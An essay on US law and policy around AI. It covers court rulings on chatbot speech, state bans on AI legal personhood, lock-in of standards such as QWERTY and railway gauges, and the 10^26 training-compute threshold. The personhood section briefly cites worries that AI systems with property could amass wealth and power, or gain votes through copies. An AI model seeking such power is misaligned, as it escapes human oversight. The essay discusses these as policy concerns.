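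*Anderson* binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. But part of its reasoning rests on TikTok's concession that its algorithm, as the complaint described it, was indistinguishable from those in *NetChoice*. The judges therefore never had to examine how the algorithm worked. *NetChoice* did not address algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

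Goldman objected that every service curates its content, so the court's logic would leave almost nothing for Section 230 to protect (*Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, 2024). Tom McBrien supported the outcome but thought the court should have reached it without relying on constitutional law (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, 2024).

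An AI developer that calls a chatbot's words its own speech may gain constitutional protection, but under *Anderson*'s reasoning it could no longer claim that the words are someone else's.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent case to raise the constitutional question. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. Garcia sued the developer and Google for wrongful death, product liability and other claims. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. They compared the chatbot to non-player characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

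On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots.) She was "not prepared" to hold that they are speech, though the Free Speech Center notes that she qualified this with "at this stage". Conway also allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", which is in tension with her doubt about whether it is speech.

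Conway thus left the question open. Courthouse News nevertheless reported that she said large language models "are not speech", and Akin Gump wrote in a headline that she had denied the chatbot free speech rights. Both overstate the order, as Davis's headnote overstated Harlan's opinion. It is unclear whether any later court has relied on the stronger version.

No other court has to follow the order, including other judges in the same district. The parties argued the point, but only on a motion to dismiss, before anyone had presented evidence about how the system produces its replies. The free speech group FIRE calls the analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such an order immediately. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

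The underlying disagreement is about whether speech needs a speaker. According to Quartz, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI output is not protected speech because nobody expresses themselves through it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes Judge Conway for doubting that a chatbot's comments and answers are speech. A middle position is to rely on users' right to receive information, which could protect a conversation even if the software has no rights and its developer did not choose the words.

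### Compelled speech and AI models

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people express messages they reject, known as *compelled speech*. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, applied this principle to an AI model when it sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's 2024 AI Act. That law was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI describes AI systems as "instruments of enlightenment and free expression". It asks the court to declare that the act "unconstitutionally compels xAI's speech", as Mealey's reported in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*.

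According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI also alleges that the act discriminates by viewpoint, and the US Justice Department has joined the case against Colorado. Another xAI claim relies on the equal protection clause, which companies can invoke because of the rule in the *Santa Clara* headnote.

Courts may never rule on the compelled-speech claim. Colorado replaced the act on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026), and the new version takes effect in January 2027. The litigation was still under way in October, with enforcement suspended (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). While the claim is pending, other courts have no holding on it to follow or misread.

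xAI has also challenged a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block it on 4 March 2026, and Lawfare reports that xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The refusal is provisional and binds no other court. An appeals ruling would bind federal courts across nine western states, but the law concerns what a company must disclose about a model, so the ruling might not settle the status of the model's output.

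Quartz uses the term "compelled speech" for a different dispute, between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful uses and, when Anthropic refused, designated the company a supply chain risk.

But Anthropic did not argue compelled speech, according to Doğa Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (March 2026). In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be the designer's own speech. Özden draws a parallel with Claude, which Anthropic trains to follow a written constitution of values.

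Anthropic argued that the government had designated it a supply chain risk in retaliation for its views. On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected that claim by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term (opinion excerpted in Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the designation exceeded the Pentagon's powers under the statute and did not decide the constitutional question.

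The ruling binds the federal trial court in Washington and later panels of the D.C. Circuit. The parties had argued retaliation in full, but the majority did not decide whether Claude's output is speech or whether the government may force a company to change a model. Citing the case for either point would overstate its holding. The ruling is too recent to have been cited much in later opinions, and it may not be final. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering further review, and that a judge in San Francisco had found a parallel designation unlawful in August.

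### State laws that deny AI personhood

Some legislatures have decided not to leave AI's legal status to judges. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee had joined them by September 2026, when AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted similar bills in 12 states. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

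The earliest of these laws had little to do with AI. Idaho passed its law before the release of ChatGPT, when the debate was about rights for animals and the natural environment. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists AI alongside bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin deal with AI directly. They would declare AI systems "non-sentient" and stop them from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office.

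For now, the bans on AI personhood change little, because AI systems have no legal rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, the bans mainly stop judges from recognizing AI systems as persons through case law. They do not settle who counts as a person under the US Constitution, which is a federal question. They also do not address whether AI agents could run a corporation, which is already a legal person.

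Supporters of the bans argue partly from principle. Terjesen and Ryall (2026) argue in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* that philosophy and common sense require the line the states are drawing. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). The practical worries are more persuasive, and AI Frontiers describes them fairly despite opposing the bans. A company might avoid liability by blaming an AI "person". An AI system with property rights could amass wealth and power, and if AI persons could vote, a company could gain votes by copying one many times.

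Corporate history gives a legislature that wants to prevent AI personhood good reason to act before anything depends on it. When Justice Black tried to withdraw the Fourteenth Amendment's protection from corporations in 1938, half a century of decisions already relied on that protection.

Opponents of the bans reply that some form of legal status might be useful. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems may need to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. An agent with its own goals and assets would have something to lose from a fine. No one knows whether real systems would respond to such incentives. AI Frontiers also objects that the bans treat every kind of status alike, from a narrow one designed to impose liability to full citizenship. A law that banned only AI voting or marriage would address fears about those and leave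 other kinds of status open.

The Regulatory Review goes too far in saying that every such law closes the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote. Few other rules depend on such a ban, so it scores low on Bell's measure of embeddedness. Inertia is a more realistic concern, because Utah's provision sets no date for reconsidering it.

The declarations about sentience are harder to defend, because lawmakers have the authority to decide who can own property but no special knowledge of whether a machine can feel. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has said that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". If evidence ever proves him wrong, a statute declaring AI systems non-sentient will still be in force until lawmakers repeal it.

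## Keyboards and railway gauges as tests of standards lock-in

The rules in *Santa Clara* and *Zeran* lasted because judges kept citing them. A technical standard can last without anyone defending it, because people own equipment and have skills that work only with that standard. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists have argued for forty years about whether it is a case of lock-in. In 1886, by contrast, railroads in the American South changed the gauge of 13,000 miles of track in two days.

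### How QWERTY became the standard keyboard

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who built a typewriter in 1867. Its keys were in alphabetical order at first, but the metal arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and made the last changes, including moving R into the top row, which let salesmen quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, from that row alone.

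QWERTY's early start gave it little protection against rivals. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in 1880, and rival makers soon found ways to avoid jams without it. Two of them sold machines with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of such machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

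David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. A typist's training had to match the office's machine, so offices wanted the keyboard most typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the one most offices had. Each new QWERTY typist or machine made QWERTY a slightly better choice for the next person, as in Arthur's model.

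David also pointed to the cost of conversion. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a keyboard layout that he said was faster and easier to learn. An early report in Time magazine fits David's account. Remington, Royal and Underwood had built machines with the new layout, but they were reluctant to put them on the general market because millions of typists had trained on the old one.

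David went further and called QWERTY "the wrong system", relying partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s. These had supposedly shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

### The evidence that Dvorak is faster

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. They retold their findings for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) and described how hard it was to find the Navy study. The Navy's own library, the Library of Congress and the National Archives could not help. Liebowitz and Margolis finally got a copy from Dvorak International, a group based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. They suspected that writers had been copying the citation from one another without reading the study, much as judges cited the *Santa Clara* headnote.

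In the study, 14 Navy typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours, and their average speed rose 75 percent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent.

Liebowitz and Margolis found that the study had measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group, it compared each typist's first and last tests. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of the early progress. They calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The stated reason for averaging was that three QWERTY typists had scored zero on their first test, but a fair comparison would have treated both groups the same way. The report also did not explain how the Navy chose the typists.

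Dvorak held the patent, so he had an interest in the result. He was also the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies during the war, and Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, later reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

Strong ran his own test in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak keyboards as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training.

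This was a better experiment than the Navy's, but it was small, and Strong may not have been neutral either. A forum post, *Dvorak keyboard*, quotes a 1949 letter in which he wrote that he was "not in favor" of buying new keyboards and retraining typists. The post is a weak source, and Strong could still have run a fair test while holding that view.

Other estimates vary widely. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4 percent faster. *Dvorak and QWERTY Keyboards* summarizes a 1980 review by Yamada that put Dvorak's advantage at 15 to 20 percent in short tests and 25 to 50 percent in routine work.

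Suppose a typist needs 100 hours to regain their old speed, about what Strong and two later studies found, and produces nothing useful in that time. The typing time needed to make up the loss is roughly 100 hours divided by the fractional gain in speed, so the smaller the gain, the longer it takes.

| Gain in speed on Dvorak | Hours of typing needed to recover 100 hours of training |
|---|---|
| 4% (West) | 2,500 |
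| 15% (Yamada's lowest estimate) | 667 |
| 25% | 400 |
| 50% (Yamada's highest estimate) | 200 |

With a 4 percent gain, a full-time typist would take more than a year to break even, and most people who type for only part of the day would reasonably not bother. With a 25 percent gain, breaking even would take ten weeks. To recover the Navy group's 83 hours in ten eight-hour days, the gain would have to exceed 100 percent. Even the Navy study reported a smaller gain than that, so it must have counted costs or gains differently.

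Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the popular story that QWERTY won because of a single typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888. They found newspaper reports of many contests in 1888 and 1889, and one of the typists who claimed the speed record used the Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. These reports refute the Cincinnati story but not David's argument, which depends on trained typists and matching machines. A record set on a rival keyboard also hardly suggests that QWERTY won by being faster.

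David gives a good account of how a small lead could grow into a standard, and that account doesn't depend on the Navy study. His claim that the industry chose the wrong system does need evidence of a large advantage for Dvorak, and the Navy study is too flawed to provide it. Liebowitz and Margolis show that retraining experienced typists was probably a poor investment, but not that QWERTY is the best layout for beginners, who have no old habit to unlearn. The studies of beginners they discuss came from Dvorak's own team, which compared schoolchildren at a university laboratory school with students at ordinary high schools.

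The economist Langlois (2009) observes in *QWERTY in the Long Run* that the dispute is about whether anyone could have corrected the outcome. If the Dvorak keyboard is about 4 percent faster, QWERTY may be locked in, but it would not be a mistake anyone should have corrected.

### A laboratory test of the QWERTY problem

Historians cannot rerun the typewriter market, and they disagree about which keyboard was better. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, therefore set up small laboratory markets where they could control which option was worse and how long a head start it got.

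Each market had four players, two of each type, and the two types were comparable to buyers and sellers. In every round, each player chose one of two platforms and paid a fee to use it. Players earned more when more players of the other type joined their platform and less when a competitor of their own type did.

Heggedal and Helland (2014) reprint the payoffs in *Platform Selection in the Lab*. In one version, each player earned 9 points a round after the fee if everyone chose the better platform, and 7 if everyone chose the worse one. A player who moved to the better platform alone earned only 1. A group could therefore stay on the worse platform just because each player expected the others to stay.

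In an experiment, 80 participants played 60 markets of 15 rounds each. Only one platform was available for the first five rounds, and it was usually the worse one. No market settled on the worse platform, according to the university's summary, HKUST (2010). When the better platform arrived late and cost more to join, it still had 90 percent of the players after four rounds.

Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, took this as further support for his view that QWERTY effects have "no economic significance". That is too strong, as Heggedal and Helland's experiment shows. They first repeated the original experiment with Norwegian business students and got nearly the same result. They then raised only the payoff for a player who had the worse platform to themselves while both players of the other type were on it. In one version, this payoff rose from 13 points to 24 before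 the fee. Nobody could expect to keep it for long, since a competitor would want to share it, and under standard theory the change should make no difference. Yet by the final rounds of that version, players chose the better platform less than 30 percent of the time.

Those groups did not get stuck on the worse platform either. They lost points because they kept switching, whereas typists supposedly settled on QWERTY despite a better alternative. Heggedal and Helland also found that when the worse platform had a head start, players were about ten percentage points less likely to choose the better one later, although this result was less certain with the original payoffs.

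Escape was easier in these markets than it is in real ones. With four players, one person's move shifted a quarter of the market, and the others saw its effect in the next round. The players knew all the payoffs, so nobody had to work out which platform was better. They could also change platforms every round without retraining or buying new equipment. The experiments therefore test whether people get stuck because each expects the others to stay put, but not the effect of conversion costs, which were the other half of David's explanation and are often the larger problem for an established standard.

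### Why American railroads had different gauges

A railroad's gauge is the distance between its rails, and a train built for one gauge can run on another only if the two are almost the same. Puffert (2000) explains how North America ended up with six gauges in wide use in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*.

Much of the early choice of railway gauge was habit. The English engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal railways with a gauge of 4 feet 8 inches. For the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he used the same gauge plus half an inch to give the wheels more room. Some American engineers who visited the line copied its gauge exactly, while others concluded only that a gauge should be about five feet. In South Carolina, according to Invention & Technology's *One Gauge*, the engineer Horatio Allen insisted on exactly 5 feet,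 and railroads in nearby states copied him. In Ohio, the promoters of one line reportedly bought a locomotive because they liked its whistle, then laid track to fit the engine.

These choices did little harm at first, because hardly anyone expected the lines to form a national network. A new railroad usually matched its nearest neighbour so that the two could exchange traffic. Puffert adapted Arthur's model to this pattern by making each line's choice depend on its neighbours' gauge rather than the most common gauge overall. In his simulations, each region settled on a common gauge while the continent as a whole stayed divided. The same happened in North America, which had nine gauge regions by the mid-1860s. In 1865 a train could reach, on average, only 18 percent of the network without meeting a different gauge.

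### The conversion of 1886

By the early 1880s most other regions had converted to Stephenson's gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, but about 70 percent of Southern track still had a 5-foot gauge. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, describes how steam hoists where the two gauges met lifted each car off its wheels so that workers could roll a set of the other gauge underneath. This took a few minutes per car, but it required yards full of spare wheels, and cars on mismatched wheels had to run slowly and could tip on curves.

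Two large railroads linking the South to the Midwest converted on their own in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors. Most of the rest belonged to the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel that had fixed freight prices since 1875. Its members agreed in July 1885 to convert and settled the details the following February.

They chose 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch wider than the standard. This was the gauge of the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection, and trains of either gauge could run on the other's track. In the weeks before the change, the railroads prepared the track and took some of their locomotives and cars out of service to alter them. On the evening of 30 May 1886 they stopped all traffic. Over the next 36 hours, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track, and trains were running again by the evening of 1 June.

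Gross estimates that the work cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in today's money. One railroad spent roughly 1.6 times its annual direct costs at the breaks in gauge, so it could expect to recover the money in less than two years.

Gross studied what followed using the cartel's records for 52 routes from Northern ports to Southern cities. On some of these routes, freight could also travel partly by steamship, which the difference in gauge had never affected. On the shorter routes, where the stop at the border had been a larger share of the total cost, the railroads' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 percent. The effect disappeared at about 700 to 750 miles.

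The cartel did not lower its prices, however, and total freight grew no faster on short routes than on long ones through 1890. That comparison would miss any growth that affected all routes equally. Still, the railroads appear to have kept most of the financial gain, and their share prices suggest that investors expected them to.

Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion easier by giving its members a place to plan it and keeping prices high enough to recover the cost. He thinks the conversion might not otherwise have happened when it did or on that scale. But other regions had already converted without this cartel, so price-fixing was evidently not essential. The South's new gauge was not necessarily better than its old one, since Puffert reports that most railway engineers today would prefer a gauge slightly wider than the standard, as the old one was. The railroads gained from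 matching their neighbours, so the best width in isolation was largely irrelevant.

### When a standard can be changed

A fairly small number of companies controlled the Southern railroads' track. They already met regularly and could set a shared date for changing gauge. A shared date was vital because an interior railroad that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. Thousands of offices and typists had no comparable way to agree on a keyboard.

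Interim arrangements also helped, though they can delay a change. The hoists let freight cross the border while the gauges differed, but they made it easier to put off conversion for years. The choice of 4 feet 9 inches was a more useful compromise because it made the railroads compatible without requiring every line to match to the half inch.

The most important advantage was probably that someone gained enough from the change to pay for it. Computers have since removed most of the other obstacles to changing keyboards. A user can switch layouts in software at almost no cost, without waiting for anyone else, and can switch back for a colleague. Few people have done so. Some may dislike using QWERTY on other people's machines, but the simplest explanation is that the benefit is too small to justify the practice needed to learn a new layout. But a large benefit is not enough by itself. Puffert's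 *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* describes breaks of gauge that remain expensive within India and Australia and at many national borders.

For rules, the shared date is the easiest of these conditions to meet, because a legislature can set one by statute and let the old and new versions run side by side until then. Finding someone to pay is harder. The railroads paid for their own conversion and kept the savings. When a legal definition or safety test is improved, the companies that built their compliance systems around the old one bear the cost, but the benefits are usually spread across the public. That cost is lowest before companies have built much, which is one advantage of the delay in writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act.

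## The 10^26 training-compute threshold

In California, New York and Illinois, a general-purpose AI model counts as a *frontier model* if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. Companies in those states have begun to build compliance systems around this threshold. It entered US policy in October 2023, in an executive order that treated it as a stopgap. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but lawmakers continued to copy the threshold.

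### How to estimate training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A language model contains *parameters*, the internal numbers that determine its output, and it learns by adjusting them as it processes text in small pieces called *tokens*. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter: two to predict the text and four to work out the adjustment. That gives a rule of thumb:

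training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. To cross 10^26 with a model of that size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

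Someone who knows the hardware can get the same answer from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a common training format, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real run. At that lower rate, 25,000 chips perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 10 million seconds, or 116 days. A less precise number format roughly doubles the chips' speed, so the same cluster would reach the threshold in about 58 days. California's definition does not adjust for number format. It counts "integer or floating-point operations" of any kind, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

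Leading developers now keep most of these inputs secret, so the research group Epoch AI relies partly on indirect evidence. To find models above 10^25, it looked for any whose test scores matched those of models known to exceed that figure, such as the original GPT-4, and then estimated their compute.

### Why the 2023 order used 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. The requirement had two main triggers, one for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and one for data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations a second (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

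The case for regulating by training compute was well developed. Researchers had found that a model's errors in predicting text fall at a steady rate as developers add computing power and data, a pattern described by *scaling laws*. Regulators could therefore forecast roughly what a training run would produce. They could also see who was preparing a large run, because it takes scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Only a few rich companies could afford such runs, so the rules would not burden small developers or ordinary users.

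None of this favours 10^26 over 3 × 10^25 or 10^27. The order does not explain the figure, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) finds no strong technical basis for it. The figure did have a practical attraction, because the government could adopt the rule without covering any existing product. GPT-4 had passed 10^25 in March 2023, but no model on the market had crossed 10^26.

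The threshold was defensible as a temporary number. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define better triggers, and it is hard to call a rough guess an avoidable mistake, in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, when it comes with instructions to replace it. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before any replacement had taken effect.

### How the number outlived the order

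California lawmakers borrowed the 10^26 threshold for SB 1047, a bill they passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model. The new law imposes lighter duties and reserves the heavier ones, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom had criticized the approach behind the threshold, but he accepted it in a milder law, where a badly chosen threshold would do less harm to the companies it covered.

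New York's RAISE Act began with a similar compute threshold, but it also required at least $100 million in compute costs and covered *distilled* models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois followed with SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three states' laws as enacted. A bipartisan draft in the US House, the Great American AI Act, would put the same definition into federal law.

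| Text | Compute line | Further test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | None for general-purpose models | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Enacted |
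| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Follows California | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Follows California | Discussion draft |

The Biden administration also used the 10^26 threshold to identify "controlled models" in its January 2025 export rules, the AI Diffusion Framework, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes. The Trump administration later withdrew those rules too.

New York's amendments suggest why the 10^26 threshold spread. A developer working in several states saves effort if they all use the same definition, so each state that adopts it gives the next one a reason to do the same. Kobayashi and Ribstein found a similar move towards uniform wording in state company law. In their study the first version was not especially likely to become the standard, but in frontier AI it has so far.

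Revoking the order did not affect the copies of its threshold. California's threshold rests on a California statute, so a court applying it need not consider where the legislature found the figure. The *Santa Clara* headnote lost its importance in much the same way once justices had stated the rule in their own opinions.

The threshold would be easy to redraft because the number appears in one definition in each law. But a state that changed it alone would lose the uniformity that New York had just given up two of its own tests to achieve.

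### The EU's rebuttable line at 10^25

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower compute threshold but gives it less weight. The act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which it defines as models whose capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. It treats training compute as evidence of those capabilities. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it qualifies, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

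The developer can then try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold has the relevant capabilities. Errors caused by a misplaced threshold can therefore be corrected one model at a time. The American definitions don't allow such corrections, so they exclude a model just under 10^26 however capable it is.

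Caputo doubts that the EU threshold will be applied as flexibly as its wording allows. The Commission's AI Office has limited staff and must choose which of many general-purpose models to test. Since 10^25 is the only clear cutoff in the article, he expects officials to rely on it more than the word "presumption" suggests.

The lower threshold, 10^25, also covers many more models. Rijo reports that by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly known models from 12 developers at or above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

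### Too many models, or too few

The American threshold may soon have the same problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute used in the largest training run of each future year from trends in hardware spending, hardware performance per dollar, and the length of training runs. In its median scenario, that compute grows 4.6-fold a year. The paper then estimates the training compute of each year's other models relative to the largest, using the distribution seen between 2010 and 2024, and counts how many exceed a given threshold.

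The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the 10^26 threshold was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. In the median scenario, there are about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and 235 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). Even in the conservative scenario, in which AI progress disappoints investors and spending levels off, far more models end up above the threshold than the handful it was meant to cover.

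The projections cover only *notable* models, meaning publicly known ones that are highly cited, state of the art or otherwise significant. They also count a model and its later refinements as one, so a regulator who counted each refined version separately would get a higher total. The Center for Data Innovation calls the result of covering so many models a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no risk of catastrophe. Covering so many would also blur the distinction the laws are meant to draw, since a regulator watching 200 models can give each less attention.

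In December 2026, Anthropic released evidence that the threshold may be too high. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the compute totals for these models include the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run.

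Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models and replied to backslashN's post, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably exceptions that exceeded 10^26. According to the California Department of Technology, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, so one such model is enough to bring a company under SB 53. But duties that apply to a particular frontier model would not cover the company's smaller ones. For example, McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, fell outside the rules because of the compute threshold.

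Anthropic's total use of computing power has meanwhile grown very fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending also pays for experiments and for running finished models for customers, neither of which counts towards the training compute of any one model.

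Developers can also stay below the threshold by distilling a large model into a small one that keeps much of its ability, or by building reasoning models, which improve their answers by doing more computation each time someone asks a question. The threshold is based on training operations, so two models with the same abilities can face different rules.

Caputo warned in 2025 that laws based on compute would weaken if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs. He expected this to happen because developers were running out of training text. McCandlish instead credits better algorithms, and he expects AI systems that do research on algorithms to speed up the shift. The threshold weakens in either case.

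The Anthropic disclosure also casts some doubt on the projection that many models will exceed the threshold. If outsiders overestimated Claude's training compute, they may have overestimated other models' too. But McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the overestimates for their models may be smaller.

### What falling training costs imply for coverage

A simple calculation shows how better algorithms affect a fixed line. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls sixfold each year. Three years later, a developer could match what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2023 with

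10^26 ÷ 6³ = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

operations. That is less than half of one percent of the threshold. The exact rate matters little here. With a threefold fall each year the answer is 3.7 × 10^24, and with a tenfold fall it is 10^23, both far below the line.

The law may still cover leading models. A developer can use its savings to train a more capable model instead of a cheaper one, so some will keep training above 10^26 operations. A model trained with 4.6 × 10^23 operations in 2026 may not need to be covered. It would have been remarkable in 2023, but many models would be ahead of it by 2026.

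Whether the law should still cover that model depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to catch any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the model is as dangerous in 2026 as it would have been in 2023, unless defences have improved, so the threshold would have to fall by a factor of six each year. If it is meant to single out the few most advanced developers, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs, by a factor of 4.6 each year in Epoch AI's median scenario.

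| Year | Line that follows a fixed capability | Line that follows the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| 2026 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^27 |

After three years, the two lines differ by a factor of about 21,000, and 10^26 lies between them. Critics who call the threshold too low and critics who call it too high can therefore both be right.

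The state laws mix the two purposes. "Frontier" refers to whatever is most advanced at the time, but the harms these laws target, mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, remain just as serious when more advanced models appear. Nobody had to choose between the purposes in 2023, because a model above 10^26 would have been both the most advanced and, as far as anyone could tell, the most dangerous.

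### The case for keeping a compute line

Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, from the planned number of parameters and training tokens. Most alternative measures lack this advantage. Tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then the model may already be a target for theft.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets out criteria that California must use when it reviews SB 53's definitions. Under these criteria, the state should prefer definitions that let developers find out early whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A training-compute threshold does well on the first two criteria.

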